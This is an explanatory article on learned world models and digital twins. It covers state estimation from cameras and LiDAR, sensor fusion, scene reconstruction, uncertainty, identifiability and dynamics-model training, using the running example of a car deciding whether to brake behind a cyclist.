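# Learned World Models and Digital Twins: Building Simulators from Sensor Data and Judging Their Projections

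## What learned world models and digital twins are

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a situation will change, usually given the actions that an agent takes in it. A digital twin is a model of one particular thing, such as a jet engine or a patient's heart, which its users keep up to date with measurements and consult when they make decisions about that thing. People build both mainly because trying something out in a model is cheaper and safer than trying it on the road or on the patient. Whether the predictions deserve trust depends on the use and on how far ahead the model has to run.

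Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a wet road. Its software must choose an action, either braking or overtaking, so it has to estimate what the cyclist will do in each case. The facts that matter include the position and speed of both, the grip of the road, a van parked forty metres ahead, and whether the cyclist means to turn. Together these facts make up the state, which is what one needs to know about the system now to predict what it does next. The software has no direct access to the state, only to observations, which here are camera images and 3D points from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Neither records the cyclist's intention, and the van may hide half the junction ahead.

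An image holds millions of numbers, and most of them have no bearing on where the cyclist goes. World models therefore usually work on a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the state. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a small example for a car-racing video game. They recorded 10,000 runs by an agent that acted at random. A network called the encoder learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers. A second network, the dynamics model, learned to output a probability distribution for the next 32 numbers, given the current ones, the action and a running memory of what came before. To simulate, the software draws a sample from that distribution, feeds it back in place of the encoder's output, picks another action and repeats. The result is a rollout, a simulated future, and its length in steps or seconds is the horizon. For the cyclist, the software would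 run some rollouts with the brakes on and some without, and compare them.

### The loop of agent and environment

This vocabulary comes from a diagram that textbooks of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and reward) have printed for decades. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds models of 3D scenes, puts the diagram into words. An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, observations of that state reach the agent, and the agent chooses its next action from them. The formal name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and its core fits on one line:

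$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(o_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *o* the observation, and *t* the time step. *P* gives the probability of each possible next state, and *O* the probability of each possible sensor reading. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

That is true of the state but not of a single observation, such as a still photograph of the cyclist, which doesn't show the cyclist's speed. Ha and Schmidhuber's results give an idea of how much this matters. When their racing agent used only the encoding of the current frame, it wobbled, missed the sharper corners and averaged 632 points over 100 trials. When they added the dynamics model's memory, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

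A world model in the strict sense is a learned replacement for the environment in this loop. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, describes it as starting from an initial state and predicting the observations and rewards that follow, and when the episode ends. Whole episodes can then run without the real environment.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

Many systems now called "world models" do something else. World Labs sorts these systems by which part of the loop they output. A renderer outputs observations as pixels for people to view. Video generators are renderers, as is Google's Genie 3, which produces frames in real time in response to a user's input. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can compute on. A planner outputs actions, as do the vision-language-action models that control some robots. In the cyclist example, a renderer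 would produce a video of the next five seconds, a simulator would produce positions and speeds, and a planner would produce the command to brake.

The division is useful mainly as a warning about renderers, which their makers optimise for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy. World Labs gives the example of a drone shot of a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. World Labs also ranks simulators as the most consequential of the three categories. It has a commercial interest in that ranking, since its product Marble is a step towards a simulator, but readers can use the categories without accepting the ranking.

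Some systems do not fit neatly into these categories. Marble turns text, images or video into a 3D scene with collision surfaces, but relies on a physics engine to move anything in it. Ha and Schmidhuber's dynamics model outputs a kind of state, but as 32 numbers that cannot be read as positions and speeds. A planner may choose good actions without explicitly predicting their results. Whatever a product is called, projection depends on the part that takes a state and an action and returns what comes next.

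### Digital twins

A digital twin models one particular system, unlike a world model of traffic, which covers cyclists in general. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual counterpart of a natural, engineered or social system that reproduces how the system behaves, takes in fresh data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. "Predictive" means that the twin must go beyond the data already in hand, so a dashboard that only displays the latest readings is not a digital twin.

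The committee that wrote the definition put the most emphasis on the two-way link between the object and the model. Sensor readings flow from the object to the model and correct its estimate of the object's condition. Decisions flow back to the object, with or without a human in between, such as a control command, a maintenance date, or an instruction to point a sensor elsewhere. The twin of a wind farm may repeat this cycle in real time, the twin of an aircraft engine after a flight, and the twin of a cancer patient after a scan.

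Some people use the term more loosely. Michael Grieves (2019), in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, gives each manufactured item its own "digital twin instance" if the item's history matters, as it does for airplanes but not for paper clips. He also counts a design that nobody has built yet as a kind of twin, which requiring a two-way link would exclude. Several experts who briefed the National Academies committee said that the term has no agreed definition, and the sentiment at a number of its sessions was that publicity about twins outweighed the evidence of success.

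In the braking example, a world model trained on many thousands of encounters can predict the cyclist's likely reactions, while a twin of this particular car can predict its stopping distance with worn brake pads and today's load. The National Academies' definition leaves the type of model open, so a learned dynamics model can also serve as the predictive part of a twin, provided that somebody keeps correcting it with measurements of the one object. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys such combinations. One of its examples is NVIDIA's Cosmos, a large world model that generates surroundings for twin simulations of robots and vehicles. These surroundings are photorealistic but synthetic, so they are not a twin of any actual street.

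The National Academies committee set a fairly clear limit to the merger. It recommends a twin with data at its core when data are abundant and the decisions stay within the conditions that the data represent. When the twin has to extrapolate well beyond the data, the committee recommends a mathematical model at the core, with the data used to adjust it. A purely learned world model has data at its core, so it belongs to the first case.

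### Forecasts, projections and counterfactuals

People use the word "prediction" for three different things. A forecast states what will happen: the cyclist will probably be past the junction in four seconds. A projection states what would happen under given conditions: if the car brakes now, the gap will stay above five metres. A counterfactual, in its usual sense, is about a past event: if the car hit the cyclist without braking, would braking one second before the collision have prevented it?

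Climate scientists have had to be careful here, because their results depend on what governments decide to do. The 2021 glossary of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a projection as a potential future evolution that depends on assumptions that "may or may not be realized". The *Glossary* for the IPCC's later synthesis report adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The panel's usage is not entirely consistent, since the IPCC (2014) described its baseline scenarios, which run forward without further climate policy, as "counterfactual constructions".

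The distinction determines how each kind of claim can be checked. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. A projection can be checked this way only if someone carries out its condition, so if the car brakes, we can't observe what overtaking would have led to. A counterfactual is even harder to check because it also requires reconstructing the cyclist's specific circumstances that day, including whatever caused the swerve.

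Recorded data can also make projections misleading, because drivers often brake in response to a danger that has already appeared. A model trained on ordinary traffic can therefore learn, correctly, that braking goes together with cyclists swerving. This is fine for forecasting, but if the model were used to project the effects of braking, it would imply that braking makes cyclists swerve, and driving software trained on those projections would learn not to brake.

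### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the cyclist swerves in one rollout out of five. That frequency can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance. Their example is a coin toss, for which even the best model can only give probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is due to ignorance. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate but be very unsure of it for lack of data.

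The one-in-five figure may reflect a well-measured habit of cyclists at junctions like this one, which further recordings would only confirm. Or the training data may include only four cargo bikes on wet cobbles, in which case the figure is not much better than a guess. The car can leave more room whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance, but its makers can also try to reduce ignorance by recording more cargo bikes. That may not be enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two sources of ignorance: there may be too little data to identify the best model of a given type, or the type itself may be wrong. More data of the same sort helps only with the first.

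*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between chance and ignorance is clear only within a particular model. In its coin example, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss with better than even odds. Likewise, a camera sharp enough to record the cyclist's glance over the shoulder would make some of what looks like chance predictable. A more practical problem is that a single probability distribution, such as the output of a dynamics model like Ha and Schmidhuber's, does not separate chance from ignorance. The distribution can be narrow, implying high confidence, even in a situation that the training data never covered.

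A model that leaves out chance is worse than one that confuses chance with ignorance. In another experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a shooting game, with a setting that controlled how random the model was. At the lowest setting, the model was nearly deterministic and its monsters never fired. The agent survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of an agent acting at random. At a much higher setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Similarly, a traffic model that always predicted a cyclist's most likely path, straight ahead, would make overtaking look safe.

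### Why a convincing video is not yet a prediction

A generated video can look real and still get the physics wrong. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*. They gave eight video generators the same starting picture and instructions for each of 40 small experiments, then measured distances, angles and timings in the resulting 1,280 clips. Many of the tests use ratios, so that unknown scales cancel out. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its launch height should rise a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed. A wheel that rolls without slipping should move forward at a speed equal to its rate of rotation times its radius.

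The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100, which is a weighted score rather than the share of correct clips. Visual consistency makes up 15% of the score and physics 85%, and a clip that scores below 80 out of 100 on consistency gets no points for physics. The gap between the two parts is more informative than the total, because an object can stay sharp, continuous and easy to track while following a wrong path.

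Human judges also find errors at a high rate. *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had experts mark physical glitches in clips from five generators. They found at least one in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. The scenes all involved a clear physical process, so the rate may well be lower for less demanding footage, but footage of a car about to brake is also demanding.

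Even with perfect physics, a generated clip would show only one possible future of one possible road. To predict anything about this cyclist, it would have to start from the actual state of this road, change with what the car does, and come with an estimate of its probability, so that someone could later find it wrong. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) meets some of these requirements, since it has generators continue an image or clip of a real experiment, and their output can be checked against the real outcome.

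### A short history

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the brain carries a "small-scale model" of reality on which it tries out actions first. Such a model need not resemble what it represents. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but reproduces its height. He added that any such model must break down somewhere. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought such predictive models into recurrent neural networks in 1990, and Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper distilled work from 1990 to 2015 into the encoder and dynamics model described above. A later survey with the same title, *World Models* (2026), credits the 2018 paper with making the approach influential in modern deep learning by showing that an agent could learn compressed representations of an environment in space and time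 and then use them to control its actions. Digital twins developed separately, in engineering. Grieves presented the concept, still without a name, at a manufacturing forum in October 2002. John Vickers of NASA coined the term, which emerged around 2010 in the agency's technology plans, where it meant a simulation that would mirror the life of one particular vehicle. Some accounts, including that of Su and colleagues, trace the idea to the Apollo 13 rescue of 1970, but Grieves objects that the twins used then were physical (quoted in RF Globalnet, 2024).

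## Estimating the state of a scene from images, LiDAR and incomplete data

A rollout starts from an estimate of the present state, so any error in that estimate carries forward. The car behind the cyclist has camera images, which don't include distances, and scattered laser points on the bicycle. It has no data from behind the parked van. Estimating the state means turning these recordings into numbers that a dynamics model can use, and keeping track of which numbers are based on measurements and which are guesses.

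### From an image to a latent state

Many current encoders start by cutting the image into patches. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 196,608 numbers. Cutting it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 256 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Attention layers then mix information between tokens, so the token for a wheel can also reflect the rider above it. A final layer, called a bottleneck, reduces each token to far fewer numbers. With 16 numbers per token, the latent state has 4,096 numbers, about 2% of the number in the original image.

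The training task determines which information passes through the bottleneck. An autoencoder adds a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the latent state, and training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt image resembles the original. The usual measure of resemblance is an average over pixels. A distant cyclist who covers one pixel in a thousand barely affects that average, so an encoder can score well even if the latent state omits the cyclist.

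Masked training hides a large share of an image's patches and has the network predict them from the visible ones. To do this, the network must learn regularities, such as that bicycles have two wheels. This helps prepare it for obstructed views, though it fills in only what usually appears in such a place. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict latent states instead of pixels. Their encoder learns to make the latent state of one view predictable from that of another, such as the next video frame. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would meet this goal perfectly, so designers add a penalty that keeps the outputs spread out.

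### From laser returns to grids

A LiDAR sweep is a list of tens of thousands of points in no useful order, whereas most vision networks take a grid as input. One option is to divide space into small cubes called voxels and compute features for each cube that contains points. At 10 cm resolution, a volume 100 m square and 4 m high has 40 million voxels, nearly all empty, and processing the full grid takes a lot of memory and computation. Many systems therefore add up the features in each vertical column to get a bird's-eye grid, a flat map with one million cells. This removes the height dimension, so a bridge over the road and a barrier across it fall into the same cells, and the network can tell them apart only if the features retain some information about the height of the points.

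An occupancy grid keeps the third dimension and records what fills each voxel. *LO-World* (2026), a system that forecasts how traffic scenes change, gives every voxel one label from a fixed set of classes. It then flattens the grid to a bird's-eye view and compresses it with the LiDAR data into a single latent state. Its decoder recovers both the grid and the LiDAR data from that state.

A range image stays closer to the sensor. In the version that Che, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *Into the LidarVerse*, each row corresponds to an elevation angle *φ*, each column to a compass direction *θ*, and the pixel value is the distance *r* to the first surface. The 3D point follows directly:

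$$(x, y, z) = r\,(\cos\phi\cos\theta,\ \cos\phi\sin\theta,\ \sin\phi)$$

Some pulses never return, so a second channel, the mask, marks which pixels hold a measurement. This prevents a missing return from being read as a distance of zero. The format also preserves the fact that the path between the sensor and each surface was empty, which a bare list of points loses.

Networks built for photographs do badly on range images. Two neighbouring pixels may belong to a cyclist at 15 m and a wall at 40 m, and a filter that mixes them with fixed weights produces a surface between the two that doesn't exist. Che and colleagues instead use attention, which weights each neighbour by its content. Their encoder turns a sweep of 64 by 1,024 pixels into a grid of 8 by 128 cells with 64 numbers each. That is 65,536 numbers, half as many as went in, which is far less compression than in Ha and Schmidhuber's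 model, which reduces each frame to 32 numbers.

The decoded point clouds were closer to the originals than those of older LiDAR encoders, with a Chamfer distance (based on the gap between each point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud) of 0.115 against 0.297 for the next best. But when the team trained the same generator on each encoder's latent states, the team's encoder ranked first on one measure of realism and last on two others, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee latent states that work well for generation. The team also trained one encoder jointly on scanners with 32, 64 and 128 lasers. Its average range error on the 64-laser recordings was 3.7 cm, against 5.6 cm for an encoder trained on those recordings alone. Handling scenes unlike any in the training data is harder than handling a new scanner.

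### Combining cameras, LiDAR and radar

Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars on its sixth-generation robotaxi, with overlapping fields of view. According to a 2026 Waymo post, the cameras read traffic lights and signs, the LiDAR measures distances by day and night, and the radar tracks distance and velocity, including in rain and snow. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, note that cameras capture colour and texture but not depth, while LiDAR measures depth precisely but returns sparse points that make objects of similar shape hard to tell apart.

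A pixel gives a direction and a laser return gives a position, so fusion needs a common frame. BEVFusion, an object detector, uses the bird's-eye grid. For each image feature *f*, a network estimates a probability *p* for each of *D* possible depths, then spreads the feature along the camera ray in those proportions:

$$F(x,y,z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\, f_{(u,v,d)}$$

If a pixel on the bicycle gets a probability of 0.7 of being 20 m away and 0.3 of being 25 m away, the software places 70% of its feature at 20 m. It adds up the features in each column to make a map, does the same with the LiDAR voxels, and stacks the two maps. Another network merges them, smooths out small misalignments and outputs boxes with a size, orientation and velocity.

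Kumar and colleagues tested how much a detector depends on each sensor by damaging its inputs without retraining it. They blurred parts of the camera images using patterns of real dirt on lenses, and deleted LiDAR points at random. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which penalises both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| Sensors in use | Clean | Cameras soiled | LiDAR points deleted |
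|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The fused detector relies on LiDAR, though the cameras make up for much of the loss when LiDAR points are missing. Randomly deleting points only roughly approximates bad weather, since fog tends to remove distant returns first.

Losing LiDAR altogether is much worse. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) found that standard fusion detectors dropped to an mAP of 0.0, even though all the cameras still worked. The layers that merge the camera and LiDAR maps had learned to depend on LiDAR, and an empty LiDAR map was unlike their training data. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues first trained a camera pathway that needs no LiDAR, then trained the whole detector with LiDAR missing from a quarter of the samples and camera images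 missing from another quarter. Without LiDAR, the best resulting detector scored 34.7, close to the camera-only result in Kumar's test. *MambaFusion* (2026), another detector trained with random sensor dropouts, kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR.

### Reconstructing a recorded scene

A list of boxes is enough for some planners, but testing a car's software in simulation requires the raw images and laser returns that its sensors would have recorded from other positions. Scene reconstruction produces these by fitting a 3D model to one recording. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour *c* and a density *σ*. To render a pixel, the software samples points along the camera ray, *δ* apart, and adds up their colours:

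$$C = \sum_i T_i\,(1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i})\,c_i, \qquad T_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j}$$

*T* is the fraction of light that gets past everything in front of point *i*. Training adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match the photographs.

3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of soft, coloured blobs. *ViSE* (2025), a system for extending street views, gives the standard definition. Each blob has a centre *μ*, a covariance matrix *Σ* that sets its shape and orientation, and an opacity *α*, so its strength at a point *x* is

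$$G(x) = \alpha\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The renderer projects each blob onto the image as an ellipse and blends the ellipses from front to back. This is usually much faster than a NeRF, which has to run its network at many points along every ray.

Both methods fit only what the recording shows. If no photograph includes the pavement behind the van, any arrangement of blobs there fits the photographs equally well, so nothing in the training favours the true one. Driving recordings are especially prone to this because, as *ConFixGS* (2026) notes, the cameras move forward along a single path, so their views overlap little and large regions go unobserved. Zhou, Liu and Lu (2026) report in *Filling the Unseen* that splatting is photorealistic near the recorded views, but when the viewpoint moves away it leaves holes in unobserved regions and artefacts elsewhere. Simulations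 often have to move the viewpoint away, for example to test what would have happened had the car overtaken.

### Filling the gaps from a learned prior

A generative model learns from many recordings what streets tend to look like. This learned expectation, called a prior, lets it fill in every region, observed or not. Most current systems use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Quo Vadis, Driving Scene Reconstruction?* (Do Tien, Nguyen Do Trung and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, training a network to add blobs wherever the original view was blocked, and reports the largest gains in those regions.

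Che and colleagues used LiDAR data to compare a real-time generator that needs no fitting to the individual scene with three methods that took between 15 and 90 minutes to fit each one. Every method received four of the 20 sweeps in a two-second stretch and had to reproduce the other 16. Across all 202 recordings, the best of the fitted methods had a smaller range error than the generator for sweeps between the given ones, 1.09 m against 1.28 m. On the 20 recordings in which the car travelled farthest, the generator had the smaller error, with 1.59 m against 1.91 m between the given sweeps and 2.22 m against 3.09 m after the last of them. One would expect this, since a car that travels farther passes more surfaces that the four sweeps did not capture.

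The comparison can be made only along the path the car drove, because it needs real LiDAR sweeps to check against. No such sweeps exist for the view from the next lane, where filling in missing data matters most.

Consistency also doesn't distinguish a correct filling from an invented one. For long rollouts, the same generator keeps a 3D map of what it has produced and adds a point only after three sweeps agree on it. This stops walls from flickering or drifting, but the generator produced those sweeps itself. If the first few show an empty pavement behind the van, the pavement will stay empty however often the simulated car drives past. *ConFixGS* more cautiously projects generated details into other views to check whether they fit, and gives them less weight in the 3D model when they don't.

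Plausible pavement generated behind a van is good enough for making varied training scenes, but in a projection about a particular street it is a guess, and a single sample doesn't show how uncertain that guess is. If one van in fifty has a pedestrian behind it, a good generator should put a pedestrian there in about one sample in fifty, so users have to draw enough samples to see that possibility.

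### Recovering a field from a few sensors

When engineers and environmental scientists estimate a whole temperature, flow or pollution field from measurements at a few points, many different fields fit the same measurements. A common approach is to interpolate between the sensors first and then train a model on the completed maps, but this treats the interpolated values as measurements.

Valencia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Spatiotemporal Field Diffusion with Sparse Supervision*, train a diffusion model, SOLID, without first filling the gaps between readings. The model receives the readings and a mask of their locations, and training compares its output only with other actual readings, so it never needs a complete field. On simulated fluid flow, its continuous ranked probability score over the whole grid was 0.069, against 0.133 and 0.222 when the team first filled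 the gaps with two standard kinds of interpolation. This error measure compares a whole predicted distribution with the true value, and equals the absolute error for a single prediction.

The error depended strongly on both the number of sensors and their placement. With sensors scattered at random in a new layout for each run, the error fell from 1.23 at 4% coverage to 0.48 at 10% and 0.10 at 40%. When sensors with roughly 10% coverage were packed into six square blocks, the error was 1.84, higher than with scattered sensors at 4% coverage. A large gap in the measurements evidently does more harm than a low average density, which is also why the area hidden behind a van matters more than its share of the field of view would suggest.

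SOLID's gains were smaller outside simulation. On air pollution readings from buses in Delhi, it scored 25.71 against 28.47 for the next-best method, an improvement of just under 10%. SOLID also produces an uncertainty map by measuring the spread of 100 samples. The spread grows with distance from the nearest sensor, and its correlation with the actual error is above 0.7. This correlation shows that the spread tends to be larger where the error is larger. It doesn't establish that the map is calibrated, which Valencia and colleagues claim, because halving the width of every error bar would leave the correlation unchanged.

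No architecture fully makes up for missing measurements. *GLU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs fields by combining a summary of the whole system with a token for each sensor, using learned weights to give informative sensors more influence. With sensors on 1% of a simulated flame, it recovered sharper flame fronts than competing methods. Its error also fell faster as the number of sensors increased. With very few sensors, though, it did about as well as the leading alternative, since all the methods lacked the same information.

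A longer record from each sensor can supply some of the missing information. *UQ-SHRED* (2026) estimates a full field, and the uncertainty in that estimate, from the recent history of a few sensors. A digital twin can keep correcting its estimate as new readings arrive.

### Why one frame does not show velocity

A single image or LiDAR sweep does not show how fast a cyclist is moving. The simplest way to estimate velocity is to subtract two positions and divide by the time between them, but this magnifies the errors in the positions.

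Suppose each sweep locates the cyclist with a standard error of 5 cm, independently of the others, and the cyclist moves at constant speed. Fitting a straight line through the positions at times *tᵢ* gives a velocity with a standard error of

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where *σₓ* is the position error and *t̄* the average of the times. For two sweeps 0.1 s apart, this comes to √2 × 0.05 / 0.1, or about 0.71 m/s. Carried forward for 3 s, that velocity error alone puts the cyclist 2.1 m off, more than enough to turn a safe overtaking gap into a collision or the reverse. With five sweeps at the same spacing, the velocity error drops to about 0.16 m/s and the position error after 3 s to about 0.5 m.

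More sweeps help less if the cyclist is braking. The five-sweep fit covers 0.4 s and estimates the speed in the middle of that window, 0.2 s ago. At a deceleration of 2 m/s², the estimate is 0.4 m/s too high, well above the 0.16 m/s of noise. Averaging over more time therefore reduces random error but adds lag. The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. A slightly crooked sensor mount causes nearly the same error in both sweeps, so it mostly cancels, but the error doesn't cancel if the laser hits the front wheel in one sweep and the rider's back in the next.

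Radar avoids the subtraction because it measures speed directly from the echo's frequency shift. But it measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a cyclist crossing at a right angle registers almost no speed. Real systems combine the two methods. *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) describes a driving model that takes up to five sweeps from the last quarter of a second, plus radar velocities. Without the radar, five sweeps spread evenly over 0.25 s with 5 cm position errors would give a velocity error of about 0.25 m/s.

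Learned encoders have to discover all this from pixels, and often fail. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined three leading types of world model on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. When the models worked from images, poor velocity estimates were one of two recurring failures, even though the models were given more than one frame.

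### When a hidden state can be recovered at all

Even unlimited data may not determine the state of a scene. The state is identifiable if every model that fits the observations perfectly recovers the same one, apart from harmless differences such as the choice of units. Identifiability can fail because the observations lack the information, as a single frame lacks velocity. It can also fail when the information is present, because different encoders can extract different sets of variables from the same observations.

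Single images may not be enough to identify the quantities that generated them. Suppose two independent quantities with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution generate every image. Plot them as points on a plane, then rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The new coordinates are also independent and have the same Gaussian distribution, so no statistical test on single images can tell them from the originals. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 proof of the general result that, without further structure, there are infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to each other.

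Time can supply that structure. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analysed a JEPA whose penalty pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution. They assumed that each hidden variable *z* is Gaussian and changes from one moment to the next by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where *η* is fresh noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. If an encoder outputs *z* itself, its successive outputs have a correlation of *ρ*. A quadratic distortion of *z* has a correlation of only *ρ*², a cubic one *ρ*³, and so on. With *ρ* = 0.9, that means 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any warping, including the swirl, makes the output harder to predict, so an encoder trained for predictability does best by not warping. They proved that the best possible encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation.

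The guarantee assumes that the hidden variables are independent of each other, that their overall distribution does not change over time, and that the noise is additive. The paper also proves that, among worlds of this kind, only those with Gaussian variables allow recovery up to a rotation. A cyclist's motion violates the independence assumption because the next position depends on the current velocity.

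*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows the variables to influence each other and adds actions *a*, with dynamics *z′* = *Az* + *Ba* + noise. The proof needs two further conditions. First, the parts of the state must not differ too much in how predictable they are. If the share of predictable variation is 0.9 for the most predictable part and 0.5 for the least, a squared copy of the first can reach 0.9² = 0.81, which exceeds 0.5. The guarantee then fails, because an encoder may gain more from encoding the steady part of the scene twice than from encoding the erratic part once, and in a driving scene the erratic part may well be a cyclist. Second, the recorded actions must vary even when the state is the same. If drivers always brake equally hard in a given situation, the effect of the braking is indistinguishable in the data from that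 of the situation.

Recovering the true variables up to a rotation is enough for prediction, but each latent number may still mix position, speed and other variables. *DSReg* (2026) makes this point and proposes a training method to separate the variables. Klindt and colleagues showed that planning with the mixed numbers gives the same plan as planning with the true variables if the penalty assigned to a state does not change under rotation. A penalty for crossing a lane marking does change under rotation, because it depends on one particular direction in space. Using such a penalty requires first finding the right combination of latent numbers, usually with labelled examples.

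All these proofs also assume that the observation contains the full state. In a driving scene, giving the encoder several frames instead of one can bring the observation closer to the full state, because velocities can be estimated from them. But the extra frames don't show a pedestrian who was behind the van before the car arrived and has not come into view since.

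## Training a model of how the state changes

To train a dynamics model, engineers cut recordings into short sequences. One sequence might contain two seconds of camera frames from the car behind the cyclist, along with the car's steering and brake commands. The model predicts the latent state at each step from the earlier states and actions, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error.

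Recordings contain no latent states to compare the predictions with, so the target has to come from the encoder, which is often still in training itself. With *E* for the encoder and *F* for the dynamics model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give an objective that many such models share. Leaving out the record of past actions, it is

$$\min_{E,F}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|F(E(o_{\le t}),a_t)-E(o_{\le t+1})\big\|^2+\lambda\,\Omega(E,F)$$

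The first term is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of what actually came next. Used alone, it allows representation collapse, a useless solution already familiar from JEPAs in which the encoder gives the same output for every input. *Ω* stands for whatever else in the training rules out collapse, and the main approaches differ mostly in how they prevent it.

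### Rebuilding the observation

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, prevent collapse with a decoder, since no network can rebuild a street scene from numbers that never change. Their system, DreamerV3, is a recurrent state-space model. It divides the latent state into a memory *h*, which involves no chance, and a random part *z*:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)$$

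The prior *p* is the distribution the model predicts before the frame *oₜ* arrives, and the posterior *q* is its estimate after the encoder has processed the frame. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), separating memory from chance lets the model forecast a distribution over futures. The memory can keep track of the parked van from one frame to the next, while *z* represents whether the cyclist swerves.

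In a training step, the software draws a batch of recorded sequences and works through each in order. It updates the memory from the previous latent state and action, then computes the prior from the memory alone. Next the encoder processes the real frame and outputs the posterior, from which the software draws a sample. The decoder rebuilds the frame from the memory and the sample, and two small networks predict the reward *r* and whether the episode continues, *c*. The software then adds up the losses and adjusts all the networks together. The loss at each time step is

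$$\mathcal L=-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$
$$\qquad+\max(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p])+0.1\max(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)])$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its contents as fixed, so the first KL term moves the prior towards the posterior and improves the prediction. The last term moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to predict. Its weight is only a tenth because too high a weight would remove information from the latent states.

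Suppose that one cyclist in five swerves and that the next frame shows whether this one did. If the prior gives a swerve 20%, the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, when the cyclist swerves and 0.22 otherwise. The average is 0.50, the lowest that any prior can achieve, so training on the plain divergence favours correct probabilities. But DreamerV3 raises every value below 1 to 1, to focus training on the reconstruction once the prediction is good enough. If the swerve were the only uncertain thing in the scene, a 50% prior would then give a loss of 1 in either case, while the correct 20% prior would give an average loss of 1.12. Real scenes often contain other uncertainty, which weakens this effect, but the effect is still a reason to check the prior's probabilities against actual frequencies before relying on them.

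Reconstruction provides a training signal from every pixel, even when rewards are rare, and people can inspect the decoded predictions. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. Earlier versions of their model needed different loss weights for visually complex scenes and for simple games in which single pixels matter. Given five frames of an unseen video and a list of actions, the model predicted the next 45 frames. Reconstruction typically fails by using model capacity on irrelevant detail, such as every leaf on a tree, because the decoder has to reproduce the whole image.

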